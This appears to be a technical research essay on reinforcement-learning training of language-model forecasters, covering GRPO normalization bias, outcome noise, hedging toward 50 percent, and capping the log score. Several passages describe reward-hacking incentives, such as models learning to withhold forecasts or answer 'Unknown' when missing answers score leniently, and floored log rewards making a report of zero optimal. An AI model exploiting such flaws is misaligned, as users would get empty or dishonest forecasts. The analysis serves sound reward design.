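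A small ε does little to prevent the drift. Suppose reports vary around 70 percent with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The Brier rewards then have a standard deviation of about 0.006 if the event happens and 0.014 if it doesn't, and an ε of 0.0001 lowers the target only from 84.5 to 84.4 percent. An ε of 0.1 lowers it to 71.5 percent, but the divisor is then almost constant, so little of the normalization remains. The drift can also stop if all rollouts converge on the same report, because every advantage is then zero.

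### Groups of two

With two rollouts, the result is exact and needs no assumption that reports are close together. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study rewards for diverse answers in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, but their observation about groups of two also applies here. Normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The centered rewards are plus and minus half the difference, and the standard deviation is half its absolute value, so the advantages are +1 for the better rollout and −1 for the worse, however small the difference.

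The higher report always scores better after a yes and worse after a no, so its advantage is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If p is 0.7 and the two rollouts report 0.7 and 0.99, the report of 0.99 has an average advantage of +0.4. Without the division it would be −0.042. The same result holds for any scoring rule whose reward rises with the report after a yes and falls with it after a no, including absolute error. Switching to a different strictly proper rule therefore can't fix GRPO with two rollouts, because all such rules give the same advantages.

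Larger groups retain some of that information, since the middle report of three can have a positive advantage whichever outcome occurs, as 0.7 does in the table above. The exact effect is harder to calculate, and Gao and colleagues had no closed formula for where normalized training would settle in their own problem with groups of four and eight, so they computed it numerically.

### More than two options

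On a question with several options, dividing by the standard deviation does not necessarily make forecasts more extreme. Ye and colleagues give a sufficient condition for sharpening, which is that the spread of the rewards never decreases from the most likely option to the least likely. The tilted target is then at least as concentrated as the true distribution, and no option loses probability relative to a less likely one. A yes-or-no question meets the condition if the reports cluster on the correct side of 50 percent.

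When the spreads are in a different order, the target can be flatter than the true probabilities. Suppose three options have true probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent. Half of a large group reports 50, 25 and 25 percent, and the other half reports 30, 35 and 35. With the Brier reward that sums squared errors over all options, both reports have the same expected reward, −0.675. The rewards' standard deviation is 0.18 if the leading option happens and 0.12 if either other option does. Dividing the true probabilities by these standard deviations and rescaling gives a target of about 31, 35 and 35 percent, so the most likely option gets the lowest probability.

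The sharper report scores better only when the leading option happens, which is 40 percent of the time. Its normalized advantage is +1 in those cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of −0.2. The flatter report averages +0.2, so training shifts toward it even though the two reports are equally good. On yes-or-no questions, the more likely answer always has at least a 50 percent chance, so this particular reversal cannot occur.

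### Why people normalize at all

The arguments for normalization come from tasks such as mathematics, where a given answer always earns the same reward. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains the division as a way of choosing a step size for each question. They assume each question has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0. If the model answers correctly with probability ρ, the variance of its reward is ρ(1 − ρ). They show that this variance limits the curvature of the average reward, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. A question with low curvature allows a longer step, and dividing its gradient by the standard deviation, √(ρ(1 − ρ)), provides one. Under further assumptions, including that updates on different questions do not interfere, they prove a better convergence guarantee for GRPO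 when the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4.

The experiments in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* partly support the theory. After 300 steps of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, normalization led mean-centering alone by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, but the gap later narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the two methods ended within one standard deviation of each other over three runs. An earlier version of the paper's abstract claimed that normalization "consistently improves stability and convergence", but the newer version limits the benefit to training in which reward variance differs enough between questions.

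This argument does not apply to forecasts of uncertain events. In the model of Ge and colleagues, each question has one divisor, so division changes the length of a question's gradient but not its direction. In forecasting, the divisor depends on the outcome. Let p be the probability of a yes, g₁ and g₀ the gradients of the average reward after a yes and after a no, and σ₁ and σ₀ the standard deviations of the group's rewards in those two cases. The true gradient is p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀, but division turns it into p g₁/σ₁ + (1 − p) g₀/σ₀. For a policy near the honest report, the yes and no terms point in opposite directions and almost cancel, so even a modest change in their relative weights can reverse the update and move the forecast away from p.

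Ge and colleagues describe Bereket and Leskovec's result as a trade-off: removing the division improves calibration but slows optimization. That description fits poorly here, because faster optimization has little value if it leads to a different forecast. A divisor that does not depend on the outcome would avoid the trade-off. One could, for example, divide by the standard deviation of the reports, which is 0.163 in the group of three whether the outcome is yes or no. The average advantages would then be −0.08, +0.16 and −0.08, with the honest report having the highest.

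Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, also analyze right-or-wrong rewards. In the limit of large groups, mean-centering alone follows the gradient of the success rate ρ, while GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √ρ. Both quantities are highest when the model always answers correctly, so the division changes how quickly the model learns different problems but not which answers it should learn. In a simulation with 6,000 simple problems and groups of eight, GRPO raised the success rate on the initially hardest quarter to 99 percent, compared with 88 percent without the division. Bay and Yearick treat the choice as a matter of priorities, because the division gives hard problems more weight but means the training objective is no longer the average success rate. Their analysis covers only rewards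 of 0 and 1. With a proper score and a random outcome, the division also changes which report is best.

### The difficulty bias and Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues removed the division in Dr. GRPO for a different reason: they thought it gave very easy and very hard questions too much weight compared with questions of medium difficulty. Bay and Yearick derive the weight on a small improvement in the success rate ρ as 1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)). This weight is 2 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. Using measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that in the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent would supply 24.7 percent of the training signal with the division, compared with 13.9 percent without it.

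This difficulty bias affects how much weight each question gets relative to the others, and it would exist even if every question had a certain answer. The tilted target arises within a single question, from the relative weights of its possible outcomes. Reweighting whole questions would not fix the tilt, because it would multiply a question's yes and no terms by the same number. Omitting the division removes both problems.

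Forecasting has its own version of the difficulty bias. If two rollouts report 70 and 71 percent, one receives an advantage of +1 and the other −1, just as if they had reported 20 and 90 percent. A question on which the rollouts nearly agree can therefore push the policy as hard as one on which they disagree widely, even though the small difference between their reports hardly affects the score.

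### One divisor for the whole batch

Rewards can be rescaled without shifting the target much. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the formula for a method that subtracts each group's mean and then divides the results by one standard deviation computed over the entire batch. A question's yes and no outcomes then have nearly the same divisor, because its own rewards contribute only a little to that standard deviation. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which proposes normalizing over the whole batch, argues on the same grounds that the bias disappears as the batch grows.

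For a rough estimate, suppose the group of three is in a batch with 31 other groups of the same size, whose centered rewards have an average variance of 0.03. The batch standard deviation is then 0.1714 if the event happens and 0.1752 if it does not. The odds of the target therefore rise by only about 2 percent, and the target is 70.5 percent, compared with 84.3 percent when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

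The evidence about this compromise is mixed on reasoning tasks. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found higher accuracy with the batch's standard deviation than with the group's in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Ge and colleagues found the reverse with their 1.5-billion-parameter model. For probability forecasts, the batch's standard deviation has the advantage of almost preserving the honest target, provided that the outcomes in a batch are not too closely related. If most of the questions in a batch depend on the same inflation report, their rewards may be widely spread after one result and close together after another. The batch's standard deviation then varies with the outcome much as a single group's does, which tilts the forecast again.

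## Noise from single yes-or-no outcomes and the pull toward 50 percent

Even without the division, training gets only one outcome per question, and much of the signal from that outcome is chance. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call this the noisiness-sparsity problem. Even the best forecaster faces uncertain events, and there are too few similar past events for the luck to average out. One concern is that a model trained on such rewards will learn to hedge by forecasting 50 percent.

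The amount of noise is easy to calculate. The Brier rewards after a yes and after a no differ by 2q − 1, and the log rewards by ln(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of the report. A quantity that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has a variance of p(1 − p) times their squared difference, so

- Brier: Var = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)²
- Log: Var = p(1 − p)[ln(q/(1 − q))]²

Both are zero at q = 0.5, whatever p is, because a report of 50 percent earns the same reward after either outcome. For an event with a 70 percent chance the standard deviations are:

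| Report | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.092 | 0.186 |
| 0.7 | 0.183 | 0.388 |
| 0.9 | 0.367 | 1.007 |
| 0.99 | 0.449 | 2.106 |

Learning depends on how clearly one report beats another. If the true probability is 0.7, the honest report of 0.7 earns 0.07 more Brier reward than a report of 0.6 after a yes and 0.13 less after a no, for an average gain of 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The standard deviation of the gain is 0.20 × √0.21, or about 0.092 per outcome. Over n independent outcomes, the standard error of the average gain is 0.092/√n, which takes 84 outcomes to fall to 0.01, the size of the gain. Even then, the worse report is ahead about 15 percent of the time. It takes 336 outcomes for the average gain to equal two standard errors.

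Detecting a forecast error at one standard error takes 4p(1 − p)/(q − p)² outcomes, where p is the true probability and q is the forecast. At p = 0.7, an error of 20 percentage points takes 21 outcomes to detect, and an error of one point takes 8,400. These outcomes always come from more than one question. A model that says 60 percent on many questions where 70 percent is right can learn from all of them together if their outcomes are independent and one parameter change corrects all the forecasts.

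Changing the scoring rule hardly helps. Under the log reward, the same comparison takes 88 outcomes. For any smooth proper rule, the slope of the reward has mean (p − q)w(q) and standard deviation w(q)√(p(1 − p)). The weight function w(q) cancels from their ratio, so every such rule has the same signal-to-noise ratio for small changes in the report.

### Why more rollouts do not help

Suppose a group contains a thousand rollouts on one question, half reporting 0.7 and half 0.6. If the event happens, every 0.7 report beats every 0.6 report by 0.07. If it doesn't, every 0.6 report wins by 0.13. The thousand rollouts show which report was better for the outcome that occurred, but they contain no more information about p than two rollouts would, one for each report. With 84 questions and two such rollouts per question, the better report's expected advantage equals one standard error. Using all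 168 rollouts on one question would not achieve this, because they would share a single outcome.

With G rollouts per question, the variance of one question's update is a/G + c. The first term comes from the random sampling of rollouts and shrinks as G grows, while the second comes from the outcome and doesn't. Averaging the update over a batch of B questions gives a variance of (a/G + c)/B. For a fixed total of N = BG rollouts, this equals (a + cG)/N, which rises with G. Extra rollouts are therefore better used on new questions, as long as each group remains large enough to give a decent baseline. Levy's (2025) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, reports no significant difference between 16 and 32 rollouts per question.

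Sharing an outcome also has an advantage, since rollouts with the same luck are easier to compare. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) examines this tradeoff for agents whose software tools fail at random, where the trainer can choose whether all rollouts in a group meet the same failures. Shared failures always remove some noise from the reward differences, but the gradient may still become noisier. In one small example with eight rollouts, the variance of the reward differences falls by 9 percent while the gradient's variance more than doubles.

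Forecasting shows a similar reversal. If the reports of 0.7 and 0.6 could each be scored against a separate outcome, the variance of the difference between their scores would be 0.042, five times the 0.0084 they have with a shared outcome. But the noise from separate outcomes would average out over many pairs of reports, so with more than five pairs they would give the more reliable comparison. A real event has only one outcome, so all reports on it must be scored against that outcome.

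### Does the noise itself favor 50 percent?

The expected policy gradient update depends on the average reward, not its variance. When the true probability of yes is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier reward of −0.25, so the expected update favors neither, although a risk-averse gambler would pick 0.5 because its reward has no variance. Which report is more likely to have the higher total reward depends on the number of outcomes. After one outcome, 0.9 is ahead with probability 0.7, but after three, 0.5 is ahead with probability 0.66. For a fair coin, if a group contains reports of 40, 50 and 60 percent, the highest reward always goes to 40 or 60, even though 50 is correct.

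When the trainer subtracts the group's average reward, the outcome adds the least noise to a report at the group's mean forecast q̄, whether or not that mean is 50 percent. The outcome y then affects the Brier advantage only through the term 2d(y − q̄), where d is the report minus q̄. The variance due to the outcome is 4d²p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability, so it is zero when the report equals q̄.

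So if a trained model's forecasts cluster around 50 percent, something other than zero-mean noise is contributing. The simplest possibility is that the model can't tell one question from another. Such a model should always forecast the base rate, the overall share of yes outcomes. If that share is 27 percent, a constant forecast of 27 percent earns an average reward of −0.197, compared with −0.25 for a constant forecast of 50 percent. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage such base-rate policies. The model needs better evidence or better reasoning to improve on the base rate. Until then, its forecasts should be near 50 percent only if about half the questions resolve to yes.

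A penalty on the variance of the reward, by contrast, moves the optimum. If training maximized the average Brier reward minus λ times its variance over outcomes, setting the derivative to zero would give a best report of

q* = ½ + (p − ½) / (1 + 4λp(1 − p)).

With λ = 1 and p = 0.7 this is 61 percent. Applying a concave function to a proper score can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. For example, rewarding the model with ln(1 − (q − y)²), perhaps to keep the numbers in a convenient range, lowers the best report to about 62 percent. Standard policy-gradient methods contain no such term. Limiting the size of updates would more likely push forecasts away from 50 percent, because the largest updates tend to follow surprising outcomes, which are what deter overconfidence.

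Models can also learn to avoid forecasting if missing answers are scored too leniently. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a contract serves as a probability. In evaluation, they gave an unreadable forecast a Brier loss of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50 percent. If −0.25 were also the training reward, reporting the true probability p would still be optimal, since it earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is never lower than −0.25. But a model that is not yet accurate would do better by giving no answer whenever its report is farther from p than 50 percent is. If it says 95 percent when p is 0.7, it earns −0.2725 on average, less than the −0.25 for no answer. The result would be missing forecasts rather than forecasts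 of 50 percent, although the evaluation would score both the same. In training, they instead used −1, the worst possible Brier reward, which removes the incentive to give no answer. A current recipe, Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, similarly gives malformed answers 0 on a scale where the untrained model averages 0.80.

Models do retreat in this way when the safe score is higher. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), models named an answer in their own words and stated their confidence in it. The safe report in this setup was zero confidence. With a Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40 percent of samples.

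Short, noisy training can also leave forecasts less extreme than they should be, but only because the model stays near its starting forecast, whether that was 50 percent or 90. The noise does not change the optimum. Some caution is even correct when data is scarce. A forecaster who starts with a uniform prior over an event's frequency and sees seven yeses in ten cases should report 8/12, or 67 percent, rather than 70. Training on yes-or-no outcomes can also make forecasts too extreme. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) attributes overconfident, brittle forecasts to training on bare outcomes, especially when a deal is far from completion. Unlike noise, regularization through a KL penalty or an entropy bonus changes the objective itself, but it pulls forecasts toward 50 percent only if the reference policy or the spread of available reports centers there.

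### A model that answered 50 percent to everything

Levy gives the most direct report of hedging. In one set of experiments, models of up to 14 billion parameters forecast resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, looking up old versions of Wikipedia articles, and were rewarded based on the actual outcomes. The models "consistently stabilized" at 50 percent for every question, which gives a Brier loss of 0.25. Levy attributes this to final outcomes being too noisy for efficient training at that scale.

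That is one failed line of work, and it is thin evidence for a general tendency to hedge because it has other explanations. If about half of the questions resolved to yes, 50 percent was the honest forecast for a model that got nothing useful from Wikipedia. And a policy that always outputs 50 percent stays there, however it got there. The training also divided by the group's standard deviation, which Levy later regretted and believes weakened the results. The division adds noise to the updates, though it doesn't itself push reports toward 50 percent.

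Levy's controlled experiment gives more evidence about speed. Levy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways on school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. The first rewarded closeness to the true answer. The second used the true answer as the percentage chance that a simulated coin flip would come up 100 rather than 0, and scored the model against the result. The third rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the models gave the exact answer about 75 percent of the time with the first reward, 65 percent with the second and 67.5 percent with the third. Training on coin flips usually did slightly worse than rewarding format alone, which gave the model no information about the answers.

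This is unsurprising, because by the earlier formula it takes about 8,400 outcomes to tell an answer of 70 percent from one of 71 percent. But the experiment counted only exact answers as correct, and answering 68 percent instead of 70 barely lowers the expected Brier reward. The experiment also used standard GRPO, so noise was not the only cause of the damage.

Overconfidence was the conspicuous problem in the 2025 experiments of Turtel and colleagues. Standard GRPO without safeguards put 39.3 percent of forecasts below 10 or above 90 percent, and omitting the division reduced this to 7.9 percent. The questions may have been uncertain, so a low share of extreme forecasts does not by itself indicate hedging. If the model were hedging, events it forecast at 70 percent would happen more than 70 percent of the time, and events it forecast at 30 percent would happen less than 30 percent of the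 time. The ECE cannot reveal this pattern because it ignores the direction of each gap between forecast and observed frequency.

### Ways to reduce the noise

The direct remedy is to train on more independent outcomes. The recipe from Thinking Machines uses 16 questions per update and 1,024 in all, so a full pass takes 64 updates. A batch of 128 questions would make each update more reliable, but a pass would then have only eight updates and the same total number of outcomes. Increasing that total requires finding or generating new questions. Turtel and colleagues generated 100,000 questions in addition to 10,000 real ones, and at that scale they had to add penalties for gibberish and for answers without an explanation.

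Chandak and colleagues extracted about 52,000 open-ended questions from 248,000 news articles. They avoided yes-or-no questions for most of their training because bad reasoning has a 50 percent chance of success on them. The open-ended questions had to be filtered, which removed more than nine tenths of the candidates. A model trained on the unfiltered questions, many of which gave away the answer, became worse at forecasting.

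A baseline that depends on the outcome reduces noise with almost no downside. PPO's value model predicts the reward before the outcome is known, so for an event with a 70 percent chance, the advantage of a report of 0.7 still has a standard deviation of 0.183. Subtracting the average reward of a large group whose mean report is 0.65 cuts this to 0.046. The remaining noise comes from the term 2d(y − q̄), where y is the outcome, q̄ is the group's mean report, and d is the report minus that mean. No baseline can remove this term, because it also carries the information about whether to raise or lower the forecast.

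Training can also use each outcome several times. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking about each event on several dates. The labels for one event are not independent, so an election upset pushes the forecasts from every date in the same direction. The extra dates do add variety in the evidence, and those close to the resolution often have less noise because the probability is nearer 0 or 1. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is 0.21 at 70 percent but 0.0475 at 95 percent.

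Soft labels reduce the noise by replacing part of the outcome with an estimate of the probability. Suppose the label is αm + (1 − α)y, where m is a market's forecast. The best report under the Brier reward is then αm + (1 − α)p, and the noise in any comparison of reports shrinks by the factor 1 − α. With α = 0.3 and an accurate market, the number of outcomes needed falls from 84 to 41. But if the market says 50 percent when the truth is 70, the target is 64 percent, and the model learns to hedge toward 50. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* uses such a blend, with α starting at 0.3 when a merger is announced and falling smoothly to zero. It takes the market's probability from a week after the forecast date.

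Levy used only market prices as labels, on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from −1.66 to −0.42 in negative cross-entropy, which is the expected log reward if the market price is the true probability. The much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. These scores measure agreement with market prices, so they show that the model learned to match prices but not whether it forecasts outcomes better.

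Whether prices or outcomes make better labels depends on how many outcomes there are. At p = 0.7, a price that is consistently five percentage points off is a more accurate estimate than the observed frequency until there are 84 comparable outcomes. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) gives a similar rule of thumb for supervised learning from human labels, which is to use soft labels when data are scarce and hard labels when they are plentiful. Another substitute for the outcome is a grade for the quality of the reasoning, which *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) obtains from a second language model with a rubric. Such a grade can avoid penalizing a sound forecast for an unlucky outcome, but the forecast with the highest grade may not be p.

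Averaging several rollouts at test time reduces a different kind of noise, the variation in the model's own reports. For a policy that alternates between 60 and 80 percent, averaging five rollouts lowers the expected Brier loss from this variation from 0.01 to 0.002, but takes five times the computation. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the rollouts share. Turtel and colleagues report a Brier loss of 0.190 for seven combined forecasts, against 0.199 for an earlier single-forecast model, but the combined version had also trained on the additional questions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of combining forecasts from that of the extra training. In their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues found that some noise remained even after pooling five rollouts, with the least in the model trained with the log reward.

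Averaging forecasts from several rollouts can also leave the result too close to 50 percent. Suppose an event starts at even odds and two rollouts find different, independent articles, each of which justifies a forecast of 70 percent. The average is 70 percent, but someone who had read both articles would say about 84 percent.

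## The unbounded log penalty and the effects of capping it

The noise in the log reward has no upper limit. If an event happens, a report of 0.1 percent earns ln 0.001, or −6.9, a report of 0.01 percent earns −9.2, and a report of zero earns minus infinity. The Brier reward for all three lies between −0.998 and −1. The slopes of the two rewards move apart toward the ends of the scale:

| Report q | Log, if yes | Brier, if yes | Log, if no | Brier, if no |
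|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.98 | −1.01 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 | −1.11 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The slope of the log score is twice that of the Brier score at a forecast of 50 percent, 5.6 times at 10 percent and about 50 times at 1 percent, whatever the outcome.

Policy-gradient training feels this through the comparison of sampled reports. Suppose four rollouts report 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.001, and the event happens:

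| Report | Log reward | Log advantage | Brier reward | Brier advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.357 | +2.163 | −0.090 | +0.425 |
| 0.6 | −0.511 | +2.009 | −0.160 | +0.355 |
| 0.1 | −2.303 | +0.217 | −0.810 | −0.295 |
| 0.001 | −6.908 | −4.388 | −0.998 | −0.484 |

A report of 10 percent was a poor forecast of this event, but its advantage under the log reward is positive because the report of 0.001 lowers the group's average so much. The average still cancels in expectation, so this adds noise rather than bias. A report of exactly zero would make the average minus infinity and leave no usable advantages.

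One such rollout also reduces the relative influence of the other groups in the batch. Suppose a batch has 32 groups of eight rollouts, the size Turtel and colleagues use, and every event happens. In 31 groups, half the rollouts report 60 percent and half report 80 percent. In the last group, seven report 70 percent and one reports 0.1 percent. The last group then accounts for 24 percent of the sum of absolute advantages under the log reward and 10 percent under the Brier reward.

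*Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports this problem in training agents that choose among a few actions. One version of the reward was the logarithm of the probability the agent gave the right action, relative to random guessing. With four actions, this reward is +1.38 when the agent is nearly certain of the right one and about −5.5 when it gives the right one a probability of 0.1 percent. The large penalties overwhelmed the signal from correct predictions and made training unstable. This evidence is indirect because the reward concerned actions rather than uncertain events.

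Ordinary classifiers routinely train on the log score without trouble because they compute the log-odds of a forecast, and the slope of the log score with respect to the log-odds is y − q, which never exceeds 1 in size. A language model instead writes its forecast as digits, which can jump from 30 percent to 0.1 percent between one rollout and the next. These jumps make the log reward volatile.

### What the log rule can tell apart

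The steepness of the log penalty near zero is also the main argument for the log rule. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance and the model reports 0.01 percent. This mistake lowers the expected log reward by 0.036, more than the 0.022 lost by reporting 60 percent when the true chance is 70 percent. It lowers the expected Brier reward by only 0.0001, a hundredth of the loss from the other mistake. An insurer who relied on the 0.01 percent forecast would collect a hundredth of the premium needed, so the log rule's ranking of the two errors seems better for rare disasters. For a question about an election or an inflation figure, few decisions depend on the difference between 1 percent and 0.01 percent.

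Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, found the same weakness in bounded rules when they trained text generators directly on scores, without reinforcement learning. In their example, the right distribution gives one of 100 labels 90.1 percent and each of the others 0.1 percent. A model that puts everything on the first label scores 0.8020 on average under their version of the Brier score, against 0.8119 for the right distribution. It scores 0.9010 against 0.9011 under the spherical score, and minus infinity under the log score. Because the bounded scores penalize the loss of the small probabilities so little, Shao and colleagues added a log penalty that applies only to labels whose probability falls below the intended minimum.

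The usual complaint about the log score, which Selten made in 1998, is that it is unbounded and oversensitive to small changes in the forecast. But it is the only strictly proper rule that depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which is very convenient when the possible outcomes are all the sentences of a language. This is no advantage on a yes-or-no question, because the probability of one answer determines that of the other.

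### Flooring the score and clipping the report

A program that uses the log reward must prevent infinite penalties, and it can do so in two ways that look almost alike in code. Flooring raises the probability assigned to the actual outcome to a minimum ε if it is lower, so the reward is ln max(q, ε) after a yes and ln max(1 − q, ε) after a no. Clipping moves the report q into the range from ε to 1 − ε and then applies the ordinary log score.

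Flooring breaks properness, and Ye and colleagues prove this for the log option in their system, where ε is 0.001. For example, an event might have a true chance of 0.05 percent, which is below the floor. If it happens, the honest report and a report of zero both score ln 0.001. If it doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, the honest report scores ln 0.9995 and the report of zero scores ln 1, which is higher. Reporting zero therefore never scores worse than reporting the true chance, and has a higher expected score.

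Clipping removes that temptation, because a report of zero counts as 0.001 whichever way the event turns out. For the same event, the expected rewards in thousandths are:

| Report | Pure log | Floored | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −3.45 | −4.45 |
| 0.0005 (honest) | −4.30 | −3.95 | −4.45 |
| 0.001 | −4.45 | −4.45 | −4.45 |
| 0.002 | −5.11 | −5.11 | −5.11 |

The expected log score rises until the report reaches p and falls after it. If p lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε, the clipped score therefore has its single peak at the honest report. If p is below ε, the best available score is the one for ε, and the clipped rule gives that score to every report from 0 to ε, including the honest one. The same argument applies when p is above 1 − ε. The clipped rule is therefore proper, because no report beats the honest one, but it is not strictly proper in the tails, where other reports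 tie with it.

The damage from flooring reaches somewhat above the floor. A report of zero beats the honest report whenever p ln(p/ε) is less than −(1 − p) ln(1 − p). For small p the right side is close to p, so the condition becomes p < eε, where e is 2.718. With a floor of 0.001, zero is the best report for every event with less than a 0.27 percent chance. The gain over honesty is never more than about 0.001 per question, so a training run will hardly notice it. (Ye and colleagues used the Brier reward in their main experiments, which needs no floor.)

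Clipping rewards at a minimum, a standard precaution in reinforcement learning, amounts to flooring. A minimum of −3 sets ε at e⁻³, or about 5 percent, and a model then maximizes its expected reward by reporting zero for any event with less than about a 12.7 percent chance.

Clipping has a drawback too, because reports inside the clipped range all earn the same reward and training can't favor the more accurate ones. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, consider this negligible for a small ε. They used PPO and a log reward, with ε set to 0.001, to train an 8-billion-parameter model to state its confidence in its own answers. They describe clipping at both ends, but their printed formula clips only the lower end, so it would still give a reward of minus infinity for full confidence in a wrong answer.

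Their model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and this coarse scale matters more than the clipping. A 0 counts as 0.1 percent and a 1 as 10 percent, so 0 has a higher expected log reward than 1 only if the chance of being right is below 2.2 percent. Under the Brier reward, with 0 counted as 0 percent, the threshold would be 5 percent.

ε sets the maximum penalty. Turtel and colleagues clip at 0.001, which caps the penalty at 6.9, and note that this punishes extreme overconfidence less than the pure log rule would. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, clip at one in a million when they score forecasts that an agent will complete its task, which allows a penalty of up to 13.8. That is reasonable for evaluation, where a large penalty affects an average rather than the next model update. Allowing only whole percentages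 from 1 to 99 limits the penalty to 4.6 without clipping.

### Scoring answers that no program can read

A rollout with no readable forecast also needs a reward, which must be below the worst valid score. Under the log reward, Turtel and colleagues give such a rollout −8, while the worst valid forecast earns −6.9. They give it −1 under the Brier reward, and the same value works for the beta-family rewards. Under the spherical reward it gets 0, because all valid scores are positive.

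These penalties for giving no forecast do not carry over from one rule to another. Zero is the right penalty for the spherical reward, but it is the highest possible score under the log or Brier reward, so a model would soon learn to give no forecast. A penalty of −1 under the log reward is a subtler mistake, like −0.25 under the Brier reward. A model that forecasts 97 percent when the true probability is 70 percent averages −1.07 under the log reward, so it would score higher by giving no forecast.

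A very large penalty for unreadable answers has the opposite drawback under group-relative training. If an unreadable answer scored at −8 replaces the report of 0.001 in the group of four above, the advantage of the poor report of 10 percent rises from 0.22 to 0.49. Training on this group teaches the model to write a readable number, but little about which number to write. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that they fit their penalties to each rule's own scale and not to the advantages, so an unreadable answer is further from the group mean under some rules than under others. They expect this to have little effect, and their results support them, since at most 0.27 percent of the trained models' test forecasts were missing.

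Ye and colleagues score formatting separately from forecasting. An unusable answer gets the lowest forecasting score, which is −6.9 for the log reward or −2 for their Brier reward, which sums over all options. A further penalty of up to 1 depends on three checks: whether the answer is in the required data format, whether its probabilities are numbers, and whether they add up to between 0.95 and 1.05. They show that such penalties leave the best policy unchanged, provided that some policy can forecast optimally and also pass every check. They do not claim that the penalties leave the course of training unchanged. Failing one check lowers the reward by 0.33, while reporting 60 percent when the correct forecast is 70 lowers it by 0.02 on average, so a model that makes formatting mistakes will learn to correct those first.

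### Bounded rules and where they put their weight

Instead of capping the log rule, one can choose a rule that is already bounded. The beta family has a weight function w(q) set by two parameters, α and β, and every member with positive α and β has a finite worst score. Turtel and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1, which makes the worst scores −β/(α + β) after a yes and −α/(α + β) after a no. The table also includes an unscaled member with α = β = ½.

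| Rule | w(0.01) | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) | Worst if yes | Worst if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Beta(½,½) | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | −1.57 | −1.57 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 1.35 | 2.83 | 1.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.67 | 3.44 | 0.28 | 0.000006 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0000000005 | 0.002 | 3.14 | 0.002 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

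A rule can be multiplied by any constant, so only the pattern along a row matters. The spherical rule resembles the Brier rule with some of the weight moved to the middle. Beta(8,8) moves so much weight there that reports of 1 and 10 percent earn practically the same reward, so a model can learn almost nothing from questions where one outcome is much more likely. Of the five models that Turtel and colleagues trained, the one with this reward improved least on the Brier score. Beta(½,½) moves weight toward the extremes instead, but less than the log rule does. If the event happens, a report of 1 percent beats one of 0.01 percent by 0.18, compared with 0.02 under Brier and 4.6 under log. No report can lose more than 1.57 under Beta(½,½).

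Unequal α and β make the rule asymmetric. Raghu and colleagues recommend α < β, as in Beta(2,4), to emphasize cases in which an agent is confident of success and then fails. But their formulas give the opposite result at the extremes. Under Beta(2,4), the penalty is 1/60 when an agent is certain of success and fails, and 1/30 when it is certain of failure and succeeds. This is because Beta(2,4) puts more weight on low decision thresholds, which suit people for whom a missed event is especially harmful, so the largest penalties go to forecasts that were far too low.

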